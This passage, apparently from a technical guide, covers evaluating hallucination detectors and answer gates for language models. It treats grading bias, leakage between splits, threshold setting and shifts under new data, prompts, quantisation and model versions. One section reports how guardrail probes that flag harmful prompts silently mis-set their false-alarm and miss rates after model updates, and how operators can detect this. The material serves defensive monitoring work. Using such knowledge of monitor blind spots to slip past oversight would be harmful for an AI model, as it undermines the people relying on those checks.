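On HaluEval, DRIFT did slightly worse than the text control. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu replaced the supplied answers with freshly generated ones, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This drop is better evidence of the problem than the control's high score, because SAPLMA was near chance on the same supplied answers and evidently did not pick up the difference in wording.

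The main result that remained was the supervised probes' performance on HaluBench, where DRIFT and SAPLMA each averaged about 0.88 across the 12 models. Some of that performance may also come from wording. The paper describes the text control as at chance on freely written answers, but its results table gives the control a score of 0.77 on HaluBench.

The results on RAGTruth, a set of responses based on retrieved documents, need even more caution. The text reports scores between 0.43 and 0.57 for every detector, but the table includes one at 0.39 and another at 0.78. Other studies found a clear signal on the same benchmark. SAPLMA scored 0.70 to 0.78 in OpenHalDet, and Rathmayr and colleagues' probes scored 0.88 to 0.89. One likely reason for the difference is the amount of training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 400 of their 500 RAGTruth examples, though DRIFT had 49,164 features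 to fit. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 examples.

The Grounding Probe also shows that a detector can work well on answers the probed model did not write. The detector uses hidden states from a separate model, the observer, that reads the documents, the question and the finished response. The observer would do the same in deployment, so training the detector on other models' responses matches its intended use.

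### Labelling the answers

A detector can look good because its score predicts the grader's mistakes. ROUGE-L, a common grading method, measures word overlap between an answer and a reference, and many studies count the answer as right if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.3. If the reference is one word and an $n$-word answer contains it, the ROUGE-L score is $2/(n+1)$. "The capital of France is Paris" therefore scores 0.29 against the reference "Paris", and the grader marks it wrong. A wrong answer can pass if it shares most of its words with a longer reference.

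In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) graded the same answers both by word overlap and with a language model, then compared the detectors' scores. The table gives AUROC for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions. EigenScore and effective rank are calculated from hidden states.

| Detector | Word-overlap labels | Language-model labels |
|---|---|---|
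| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Changing the grader moved semantic entropy from last place to first among these four. The paper reports that perplexity's score fell by 45.9%, but that figure is relative to the lower score. The drop is 31% of the original score. The effect also varied by model. With Llama-3.1-8B, average AUROC fell or barely changed for four of the six detectors, fell sharply for one, and rose from 0.547 to 0.617 for the other.

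Answer length explains much of the inflation. Answers longer than 100 tokens consistently fell below the overlap threshold, even when they were right, and EigenScore and effective rank correlated strongly with length. A detector that mostly measures length will therefore predict these labels well. Janiak and colleagues confirmed this by repeating sentences within Mistral's answers. Four repetitions raised AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetitions added no information.

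Language-model graders make mistakes too. Three people checked 200 answers, deliberately including some on which the two grading methods disagreed. They agreed that 40% of the answers marked wrong by word overlap were wrong, compared with 74% of those marked wrong by the language model. These rates would probably be better on an ordinary sample, but a tester should still grade some answers by hand and report how often the automatic grader agrees. It is better to use a more reliable check where one exists, such as running code to grade it. OpenHalDet uses a language-model grader even for code.

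Length is also a useful baseline when the labels are good. With language-model labels and five example answers in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity.

Labels also depend on how the grader treats replies such as "I don't know". Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations, *CHORD* (2026) groups them with correct answers, and OpenHalDet leaves them out. If a model gives 600 right answers, 300 wrong ones and 100 refusals, its accuracy is 60%, 70% or 67% respectively. Counting refusals as hallucinations also lets a detector score well by recognising refusal phrases. For a gate, leaving refusals out is the most sensible rule, because the model has already abstained. The tester should still count those questions when calculating coverage.

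Finally, the label should not use the same samples as the score, which is the overlap that flattered final entropy in Cochran's study.

### Splitting the questions

All answers to the same question belong together in either the training set or the test set, as do answers to near-duplicates such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" If they are split between the two sets, a probe can memorize which questions the model gets wrong. The tester can detect this by refitting the probe with these answers kept together and checking whether its AUROC falls.

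This mistake is easy to make with datasets that have several answers per question. The version of TruthfulQA that Lee and colleagues used has 4,135 examples from 817 questions, or about five per question. In a random five-fold split, a question with five answers almost always has some in both the training and test parts. Lee and colleagues balance right and wrong answers across the folds, but their main text doesn't say whether they kept each question's answers in the same fold.

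Overlap between training and test inputs may have only a small effect. RAGTruth pairs each set of source documents with responses from six models. Rathmayr and colleagues held out one model at a time and removed every training example that shared its documents with the test examples. AUROC changed by only −0.003 on average. In that task, however, the label depends mostly on what the response adds to its documents. A probe has much more to gain from memorizing a factual question that a model always gets wrong.

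### Choosing the layer and regularisation

A probe reads hidden states from one or more layers, and the best layer varies by model. Choosing the layer by test results would make the probe look better than it is, so the tester should compare layers by cross-validation within the training set. Lee and colleagues did this with a method that picks five layers and averages their probes. Without using test results to choose layers, the method had an average AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the single layer that turned out best, 0.941 for the middle layer and 0.918 for the last one.

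Regularisation, a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small, matters at least as much. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so a probe trained without it can memorise its training answers. A large gap between training and test scores reveals this. One of Rathmayr and colleagues' probes scored 0.9995 on its training data and 0.801 on the test set. Reducing the hidden states to 512 dimensions raised the test score to 0.894. Stronger regularisation on the full hidden states worked equally well.

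Baselines need to be tuned as carefully as the new method, or better tuning will account for part of the new method's lead. In one of Lee and colleagues' comparisons, their method scored 0.960 and an earlier probe scored 0.889. Giving the earlier probe the same regularisation raised its score to 0.921, which cut the lead from 0.071 to 0.039.

A shuffled-label test can catch some other errors at this stage. The tester assigns the labels at random and repeats the whole fitting procedure. AUROC should then be close to 0.5, as it was for Lee and colleagues. A clearly higher score would mean information about the test labels is leaking into the fitting.

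### Setting the threshold

A probe's scores on its training answers are too confident, so the tester uses a separate calibration set to pick the threshold that meets the coverage target or error limit. The tester then keeps that threshold fixed when running the gate on the test set.

If the tester instead picks the threshold on the test set, the gate will seem to hit its target exactly. A threshold picked on separate calibration questions usually misses by a little. With 500 calibration questions and 500 test questions from the same source, a gate set for 80% coverage could easily let the model answer 75% to 85% of the test questions by chance. A much larger miss suggests that the two sets differ, which the next section covers.

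Using a default threshold of 0.5 can also give poor results. Rathmayr and colleagues flagged a response as hallucinated if the probe gave it a probability above 0.5. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of hallucinated responses that the probe flags with the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated. On the full test set, where 34.9% of responses were hallucinated, their best probe had an F1 of 0.763. On responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which hallucinated about 10% of the time, F1 was about 0.40, although AUROC was still above 0.81 for both models.

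Much of this fall could occur even if the probe's error rates stayed the same. Suppose a probe flags 80% of hallucinated responses and 16% of supported ones, and a gate withholds whatever it flags. For 1,000 responses, the results would be:

| | 35% hallucinated | 10% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated responses withheld | 280 of 350 | 80 of 100 |
| Supported responses withheld | 104 of 650 | 144 of 900 |
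| F1 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Coverage | 61.6% | 77.6% |
| Selective risk | 11.4% | 2.6% |

F1 falls because most of the withheld responses are now good ones, but users receive more responses and fewer of them are wrong. F1 can therefore be low even when the gate lets few errors through. The threshold may be too strict for a model that rarely hallucinates, and an operator could find a better one with calibration data from that model. The fall to 0.40 is larger than the fall in this example, so the probe was probably also worse at separating good responses from wrong ones for these two models.

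Combining different models' responses can raise AUROC too. The same probe scored 0.894 on all the responses together but averaged 0.857 when each model was evaluated separately. Hallucination rates ranged from 9.3% to 55.8% across the models, so the probe could order many pairs of responses correctly just by giving higher risk scores to responses from models that hallucinate more. A gate for a single model can't use these differences, so its operator should look at the score for that model alone.

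### Scoring the test set once

Each time testers use the test results to choose between variants, they may keep one that scored well by luck. Suppose 20 gates all have a true selective accuracy of 80%, and each lets through 100 test answers. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 87% on average. Gates tested on the same questions tend to make the same errors, so the best score would be closer to 80%, but the winning gate would still tend to score lower on new questions than it did on the test.

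Rathmayr and colleagues are unusually open about having scored about 944 configurations on their test set and chosen two settings based on the results. One was the weight used to average the probe's score with that of a second detector. Their chosen weight gave an AUROC of 0.9240, compared with 0.9236 for a simple average. F1 changed more, from 0.804 with the simple average to 0.820 with the chosen weight, because changing the weight moved the scores relative to the fixed threshold of 0.5.

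To estimate the inflation, they repeatedly split the test set in half, chose the best of 84 combinations on one half and scored it on the other. On average, the chosen combination's AUROC was 0.002 higher and its F1 0.007 higher on the half used to choose it. These differences are small, but the test set had 2,700 responses and the combinations were similar to each other. The inflation could be much larger with 150 test questions and a wide range of detectors.

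A tester who has already looked at the test set many times can still get a clean estimate by labelling a few hundred new questions and scoring only the chosen gate on them.

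## Carrying a threshold to new questions, settings and model versions

A gate can miss its target on new data because the detector no longer ranks right answers above wrong ones, in which case no threshold will help. It can also miss because the scores have shifted, so that the old threshold passes more or fewer answers than the operator intended even though the ranking is as good as before. A new threshold fixes this second problem. AUROC will show a loss of ranking quality, but because it uses no threshold, it won't show that the scores have shifted.

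### Moved scores and lost ranking

Suppose a gate flags any prompt that scores above a threshold, and its operator wants to flag 1% of harmless prompts. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. A model update then raises every prompt's score by half a standard deviation. The threshold is now 1.83 standard deviations above the harmless prompts' mean, and the gate flags about 3.4% of them. AUROC doesn't change, because the prompts keep the same order.

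If the scores also spread out by 20%, the share of harmless prompts the gate flags rises further, to 6.4%. AUROC still doesn't change as long as every score shifts and stretches by the same rule. The relative increase is largest for strict targets. With a 5% target, the rise of half a standard deviation alone takes the rate to 12.6%, which is 2.5 times the target, compared with 3.4 times for the stricter target.

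Coverage also changes when scores shift and the threshold stays fixed. A gate that passes 80% of answers has its threshold 0.84 standard deviations below the mean score. If all scores fall by half a standard deviation, coverage drops to 63%. Selective accuracy will probably rise, so an operator who watches only accuracy could mistake the change for an improvement.

A few hundred graded answers from the new conditions can distinguish the two failures. The tester applies the old threshold and records coverage and selective risk, then moves the threshold until coverage returns to its old level and records the risk again. If the risk at the old coverage is about the same as before, changing the threshold is enough. If it is clearly higher, the ranking has deteriorated or the model is making more mistakes. AUROC on the new answers roughly indicates which.

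### New questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) say they were the first to study this problem in language processing, in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They used BERT, a small model that answers a question by picking out a span of words from a passage, and trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Half of each test set came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, such as questions about news articles. When the model answered every question, it got 81% right on SQuAD but only 18% to 48% on each of the others.

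The simplest gate used the probability that the model assigned to its answer. This probability was lower on unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to reflect the drop in accuracy. Among answers with a probability of 0.6, about 80% were right if the question came from SQuAD and about 45% if it came from elsewhere.

When the test set contained only one kind of question, the model's probability ranked answers about as well as a detector trained for the purpose. The detector was clearly better only when the test set mixed different kinds. The ranking therefore fails when one gate handles two kinds of question that need different thresholds, because wrong answers to unfamiliar questions score above right answers to familiar ones.

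The trained detector was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It predicted whether an answer was right from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Kamath and colleagues trained it on SQuAD questions and on questions from a second dataset, which was never the unfamiliar one used in the test. These are averages over the 20 possible pairs of datasets:

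| Gate | Questions answered at 80% accuracy | Questions answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Same, with the second dataset added to the model's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Detector trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Detector trained on SQuAD and the second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect detector on the original model | 74.9% | 66.6% |

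With the same amount of data, the second dataset was more useful for training the detector than for training the model. It helped most when it resembled the unfamiliar questions. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets as passages, each helped with questions from the other, while no dataset helped much with the multi-step questions of HotpotQA. Without passage length as an input, the detector answered 51.7% of questions at 80% accuracy instead of 56.1%. Passage length differs greatly between datasets, so some of the detector's advantage may come from recognising which dataset a question came from.

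These coverage figures use the threshold that works best on the test questions, so they measure only ranking. A threshold carried over from SQuAD could do far worse. The model is 81% accurate on SQuAD without abstaining, so an operator who aimed for 80% accuracy there would accept every answer. Accepting every answer on the mixed test sets would give an average accuracy of about 60%.

A detector can also lose most of its ranking ability on a new kind of task, as Yadav and colleagues' diffusion-model probe did.

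Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) moved thresholds from one dataset to another in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They tested three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the chosen option as the score. Their rule tries 100 thresholds and uses graded answers to find the loosest one that keeps the error rate at or below 10%, with 95% confidence.

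Salem and colleagues set thresholds on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, and applied them to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with four. For Llama-3.1-8B, the MMLU-Pro threshold let through 28.8% of the ARC answers, compared with 69.5% for a threshold set on ARC itself. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, no answers got through. Salem and colleagues suggest that the scores had shifted further for these two models. But both models got more than 56% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and no useful threshold met the 10% limit even on that test, so there was none to carry over to ARC.

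The gate also answered nothing when they carried its threshold from NQ-Open to TriviaQA, both of which ask for free answers. It still answered nothing when they set thresholds on up to 500 TriviaQA examples and no NQ-Open ones, so the transfer can't be the cause. More likely, no threshold could meet the 10% limit on TriviaQA with these models and scores. They conclude instead that the two tasks are structurally incompatible.

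Difficulty matters within a single dataset too. With a threshold set on hard ARC questions, the model abstained on every easy one, although with a threshold set on easy questions it would have answered them all with an error rate of 0.8%. Applying a threshold set on easy questions to hard ones is more dangerous. When another model's scores defined which questions were hard, Qwen was wrong on 23.3% of the hard questions it answered using such a threshold.

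Even a moderate change in the mix of easy and hard questions can bring the error rate up to the limit. Qwen's error rate averaged 9.9%, just under the 10% limit, when calibration questions were split equally among easy, medium and hard but half the test questions were hard. The rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix didn't change. Part of this increase came from defining difficulty by the gate's own score, but the rate still exceeded the limit in 31% of trials when difficulty was defined by another model's score.

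Salem and colleagues mainly propose setting separate thresholds for groups of questions, with a fallback for groups that are too small. This largely prevented such failures, but the model also answered far fewer questions. When they set a single threshold to match the group method's coverage, it protected the worst-affected group about as well in five of six comparisons. However, an operator without the group method would not know what coverage to match.

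### How many graded answers a new threshold needs

If the old threshold doesn't transfer, the operator has to grade some answers to the new questions. If the sample is too small, it can't certify a limit on the error rate, even when every answer is correct. For example, a gate with a true error rate of 10% has a probability of $0.9^{25} = 0.072$ of making no errors in 25 answers. That is more than the 5% chance of a mistake that 95% confidence allows, so 25 correct answers cannot certify a 10% limit. With 29 answers the probability is 0.047, so 29 correct answers are enough.

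In general, $n$ answers with no errors certify an error rate of at most $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$ if

$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta.$$

A 5% limit therefore needs 59 clean answers and a 1% limit needs 299. If the sample contains $k$ errors, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=\delta,$$

and the gate passes if $p$ is at most $\alpha$. For a 10% limit with 95% confidence, the requirement grows quickly:

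| Errors found | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded answers needed | 29 | 46 | 61 | 103 |

The 29 answers must be ones that the gate lets through, so at 50% coverage an operator would need about 58 questions. The minimum is also a poor sample size to plan for, because a good gate will often fail the test. A gate with a true error rate of 5%, half the limit, has only a 23% chance of producing 29 answers without an error. With 103 answers and up to five errors allowed, its chance of passing is about 59%.

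Salem and colleagues measured how Llama's coverage on ARC grew with the number of graded ARC examples. They compared using those examples alone to pooling them with the MMLU-Pro examples.

| Graded ARC examples | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, ARC examples only | 0% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Coverage, pooled with MMLU-Pro | 32.7% | 33.7% | 35.8% | 38.6% | 41.7% |

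Pooling gave higher coverage with 25 or 50 examples and much lower coverage with 100 or more. But a bound calculated on the pool applies only to the pool, which is mostly not ARC, so it doesn't guarantee anything about errors on ARC.

Grading mistakes also use up the error allowance. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, Qwen's coverage on ARC fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and with 10% flipped it fell to 8.5%. Most flipped labels turned a right answer into an apparent error, so the rule let the model answer fewer questions. A grader that marked wrong answers right would have the opposite effect.

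Even without any shift, when the calibration and test questions both came at random from ARC, their rule's measured error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of trials, instead of the intended maximum of 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions. Testing many thresholds probably contributed too, because the Clopper–Pearson bound holds for a threshold fixed in advance, whereas the rule tests 100 and keeps the loosest one that passes. The limited size of the test sets probably also contributed, since the error rate measured in a trial could exceed 10% by chance. An operator can avoid the problem of multiple thresholds by using some of the graded answers to choose a threshold and the rest to certify it.

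### New prompts and serving settings

Changing the prompt can invalidate a threshold even if the model and the questions stay the same. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen with a default prompt, then applied it to answers from a formally worded prompt and from one that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Prompt | Errors, old threshold | Coverage, old threshold | Errors, new threshold | Coverage, new threshold |
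|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.3% | 86.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% |
| Formal | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Reasoning | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |

The formal prompt made almost no difference. With the reasoning prompt, the error rate was twice the limit, and setting a new threshold brought it back down. Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to the reasoning prompt spreading the model's probability more thinly, even on questions it gets right. That would explain the lower coverage but not the extra errors, because if the scores had only fallen, the remaining answers would have been more accurate.

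The gate was worse with the reasoning prompt at every comparable point. Its error rate was nearly three times as high as with the default prompt, although it answered fewer questions. The new threshold met the limit only by cutting coverage to 36.0%. The results don't show whether the model was less accurate with the reasoning prompt or its probabilities ranked the answers less well. An operator in this position should consider changing the prompt back or finding another detector before accepting the lower coverage.

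Serving settings can also change the scores. Temperature controls how concentrated a model's probabilities are. Suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the leading option's probability becomes 0.84, and at 2 it becomes 0.60. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 would withhold the answer at a temperature of 1 and pass it at 0.5. With only two options, the order of the questions by confidence stays the same, so only the threshold fails. With more options, the order can change as well.

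In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured the effect of such changes by varying temperature and quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. They tested 12 configurations, combining three levels of precision with four temperatures, on eight small models and four datasets.

Their "coverage" is conformal coverage, not the share of questions answered. The method scores each option as one minus its probability. It scores the right option on each of $n$ calibration questions and uses the $\lceil 0.9(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest score as the threshold. For a new question, the prediction set contains every option scoring at or below the threshold. If nothing has changed since calibration, the set should contain the right option at least 90% of the time.

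The main test ran each model at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. The threshold came either from the same configuration or from one of the other 11. These are averages over the eight models:

| Dataset | Same configuration | Average of the other 11 | Worst of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBPedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

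On the fourth dataset, MobileActions, average coverage was within a few points of the target. Coverage also differed widely between models on the same dataset. With thresholds from other configurations, average coverage on DBPedia-14 was 0.795 for Qwen2.5-3B but 0.946, above the target, for Qwen2.5-7B.

The way temperature changes probabilities suggests when coverage will rise or fall, though Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory that predicts this. The threshold amounts to a minimum probability that the right option reaches on 90% of the calibration questions. On a hard test, the right option often has a very low probability, which a high temperature raises. A minimum set at a high temperature is then too strict at a low one, and coverage falls because many right options don't reach it. If a model is right more than 90% of the time, the minimum comes from a question on which the right option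 had the highest probability. A high temperature lowers that probability, so the minimum is too lenient at a low temperature and coverage rises. This was the case for Qwen2.5-7B on DBPedia-14, where its prediction sets held only 0.92 labels on average and still contained the right one 91% of the time.

The study does not show how much an answer gate's error rate would shift under the same changes. But a gate that applies a fixed threshold to the same probabilities is subject to the same shifts. It is safest to set the threshold in the exact configuration that will serve users. If the configuration can vary, the operator could set a threshold for each one and use the strictest. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested the conformal version of this approach, which restored coverage in nearly every case but often produced larger prediction sets. An answer gate would instead abstain more often.

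A new threshold can't undo the damage quantisation does to a model. Salem and colleagues set new thresholds at each precision and kept average error rates at or below 7%, but Qwen's coverage still fell from 84.9% at 16-bit to 75.6% at 4-bit, and Gemma's from 29.4% to 5.8%.

### New model versions

A probe is especially vulnerable to model updates because it reads hidden states, whose meaning can change between versions. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens when an operator replaces the model but keeps the same probe and threshold. Their gate screens for harmful prompts rather than wrong answers. It averages the model's hidden states over the prompt, scores the average with a linear probe, and flags the prompt if the score reaches the threshold.

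They trained each probe on the old model and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the same prompts through the new model and measured how many harmless prompts the gate flagged. The main results cover 16 updates of public models, two of them tested on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases. They split the harmless prompts into calibration and test sets 1,000 times and averaged the results to reduce the influence of any one choice of calibration prompts.

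In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. If the scores were normally distributed and their spread did not change, the mean score of harmless prompts would have to rise by about 1.3 standard deviations to produce that increase. Yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases. The table shows seven of them. A ratio of 1 means that the gate flagged as many harmless prompts after the update as before.

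| Update | Ratio of harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
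| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, first to second fine-tuned version | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(The first ratio is 17.4 and not 15 because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 divisions.)

Detection rose wherever false alarms rose sharply, because the scores of harmful prompts rose along with those of harmless ones. After the last Mistral update, by contrast, the gate raised almost no false alarms but missed nearly two thirds of harmful prompts, up from about a quarter. Someone tracking only the number of alarms could easily mistake this for an improvement.

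Shire and Kim count a case as damaged if the false-alarm rate at least doubled or at least halved. By that rule, the update damaged eight of nine cases in the first phase of their study and three of nine in the second. The second phase is probably closer to what most operators will face. The first mostly replaced a base model with its instruct version, which few operators would do while a working gate was in place. It also gave the instruct models prompts without their usual chat format. Since the phases differed in both respects, the gap between them can't be attributed to the kind of update alone.

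The outcome also depends on which positions the probe reads. In a second-phase check, false alarms did not double for probes that read only the last position of the formatted prompt. The updates from Llama-3 Instruct to Llama-3.1 Instruct and from Qwen2 Instruct to Qwen2.5 Instruct cut false alarms by at least half. The layers were also chosen afresh for this check, so the reading position may not be the only reason for the difference.

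A 5% target was somewhat less fragile, as the normal example suggests. The rate at least doubled in five of the 18 cases, compared with ten at 1%, and again fell by more than half in one. But in the five cases that improved, the ratios only dropped from between 2.1 and 3.2 at the 1% target to between 1.6 and 1.8 at the 5% target, so their thresholds had still moved noticeably.

#### Why the rate moves

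Most of the change comes from the mean and spread of the harmless prompts' scores. If the mean and standard deviation are $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ before the update and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it, Shire and Kim replace each old score $s$ with

$$\tilde{s} = \mu_1 + (s-\mu_0)\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

and count how many of these modelled scores reach the old threshold $T$. This keeps the shape of the old distribution and changes only its position and width.

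The second phase tested the model on 63 combinations of update and layer, with predictions recorded in advance. The model matched the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of them. Many of those rates had barely moved, which made them easy to match. Of the 22 that had moved by more than that factor, the model matched 17, while a variant that allowed for a change in the mean but not in the spread matched 9. The model needs scores from the updated language model, so it can explain a change after the fact but can't forecast one.

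The size of a model update is a poor predictor of the threshold error it causes. On a standard measure of similarity between hidden states, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 scored at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer tested, yet false alarms tripled. In a separate experiment, Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model for 25, 100 and 400 steps. The threshold error was largest after 25 steps with all three training sets. The error was more than five times as large after training on safety data as after training on general instructions.

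#### Checking and resetting the threshold

An operator can detect the problem without labelling anything new. The stored harmless prompts that set the threshold are still harmless, so the operator can run them through the new model and compare the scores. Shire and Kim estimate the change in the false-alarm rate from the means and standard deviations of these stored prompts:

$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)},$$

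where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The check raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the normal example with a shift and a wider spread, $G$ would be 6.4.

They compared this check with three others on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase. One raises an alarm if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. Another uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check for any change in the distribution of the scores.

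| Check | Damaged cases detected | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimate from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule missed almost everything, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm for nearly half of the harmless updates. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the estimate and is easier to explain. But with 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, the count starts at only about ten, so it can reveal a large change but not a rise from 1% to 1.3%.

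Setting a new 1% threshold on the stored prompts brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase cases. This requires running 1,000 prompts through the new model once. The reset may not restore the old detection rate. For the worst-affected Mistral update, that rate was 39.6% before the change and 35.1% after the reset. Mapping the new model's hidden states back onto the old model's is more complicated and was less reliable. With one of the two mapping methods, the false-alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case.

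The stored prompts need to resemble live traffic. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the gate flagged 1.2 times as many ordinary harmless prompts as before, but 2.2 times as many safe prompts written to sound dangerous. Checking only the ordinary prompts would have missed the problem.

### From harmful prompts to wrong answers

An answer gate that uses a probe faces the same basic risk. A model update can shift and stretch the probe's scores, and a high AUROC on the new version doesn't show that the old threshold still works. The ratios probably don't carry over to an answer gate, since a probe for correctness detects a different signal.

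After a model update, an operator can reuse only some of the stored labels to reset the threshold. Labels that mark prompts as harmless still hold because they don't depend on the model, but labels that mark answers as correct may not, since the new model may answer the same questions differently. The operator therefore has to generate new answers to the stored questions and grade them again. This takes little work if the questions have reference answers and a reliable automatic grader, but much more if people must judge each answer.

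The operator can restore coverage without labels by running the stored questions through the new model and adjusting the threshold until the share of answers that pass returns to its previous level, such as 80%. This also restores the old error rate if the model's accuracy and the detector's ranking haven't changed, but checking that condition requires graded answers. The ranking is also less likely to hold for an answer gate than it was in these tests, because an update can change which questions the model gets right.

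Adjusting the threshold on live traffic is riskier than adjusting it on a fixed set of questions. Shire and Kim tested a version of this by setting the new threshold so that the gate flagged the same share of unlabelled traffic as before the update. This worked while 1% of the prompts were harmful. When that share rose to 5% after the update, keeping the overall flag rate constant meant raising the threshold, and on one of the two datasets the gate then caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts. An answer gate that holds coverage at 80% has the same weakness, because it will still answer 80% of questions when they become harder, and so make more mistakes. Similarly, an easier mix of questions can make an unchanged gate look better.

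## Running the gate on live outputs

In live use, questions arrive one by one, a gate has to produce its scores in time, and an abstention can change what the user does next. The end-to-end, shadow and acting stages add these conditions gradually, so the cause of a failure is easier to find.

### What to freeze beforehand

Before the first live question, the operator should fix everything that could change the result:

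- the model version, prompt, decoding settings and numerical precision
- the detector, including its layer, scaling, weights and the number of samples it draws
- the threshold, and the rule for tied scores
- what the system does after withholding an answer, and what it does if the detector fails or takes too long
- the grading rule, the length of the trial and the result that would count as success.

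The number of samples affects how many cases pass a unanimity rule. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, had a model vote repeatedly on which of two web pages had won a real A/B test. With 16 to 20 votes per test, the votes were unanimous on 25% of tests. That share rose to 42.0% when recalculated with only five of the votes, and to 55.5% with three. An operator who cut the number of votes to three to save time would more than double coverage without changing the unanimity rule.

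The safest approach is to save the frozen parts as one file and load that file in the live system. Yadav and colleagues saved their probe's scaling, weights and a threshold for each coverage level this way. The tester can then run a few hundred stored answers through the live code and compare the new scores with the stored ones. If the scores differ by more than rounding, the live system is running a different detector from the one that passed the offline test.

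### From new answers to real users

In an end-to-end run, the tester should grade every answer, including those the gate withholds, to get the ungated result on the same questions.

In shadow running, the operator can also see coverage on real traffic by day and by topic, how long scoring takes when the system is busy, and how often the detector returns no score. Users should notice no difference, but they might if the detector alters the model. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, improved their probes with adapters, which are small trained additions to the model's weights. Without a penalty for changing the model's behaviour, the adapters cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a general knowledge test from 70.9% to 63.4%. With a suitable penalty, the score was 71.2%. A shadow run with such a detector needs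 a comparison group that receives answers from the original model.

When the gate starts to act, the operator should randomly assign users, not individual messages, to the gated or ungated system. Otherwise the same person might get an abstention from the gated system, ask again and get an answer from the ungated one. The gate should still score answers in the ungated group. If the gate makes users wait for a complete answer, it may also help to delay answers in the ungated group by the same amount. Any difference in how many users give up is then due to the abstentions, not the wait.

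Each decision should leave a record with at least these fields:

| What to log | Why |
|---|---|
| Score and threshold | To work out what another threshold would have done |
| Decision, or the reason there was no score | To separate abstentions from timeouts and crashes |
| The withheld answer | To grade it later |
| Versions of the model, detector, prompt and settings | To trace a change in the scores to its cause |
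| Time to the first word, to the decision and to the final reply | To measure the delay users experience |
| Point in the answer at which the gate stopped it | To see how much the user had already read |
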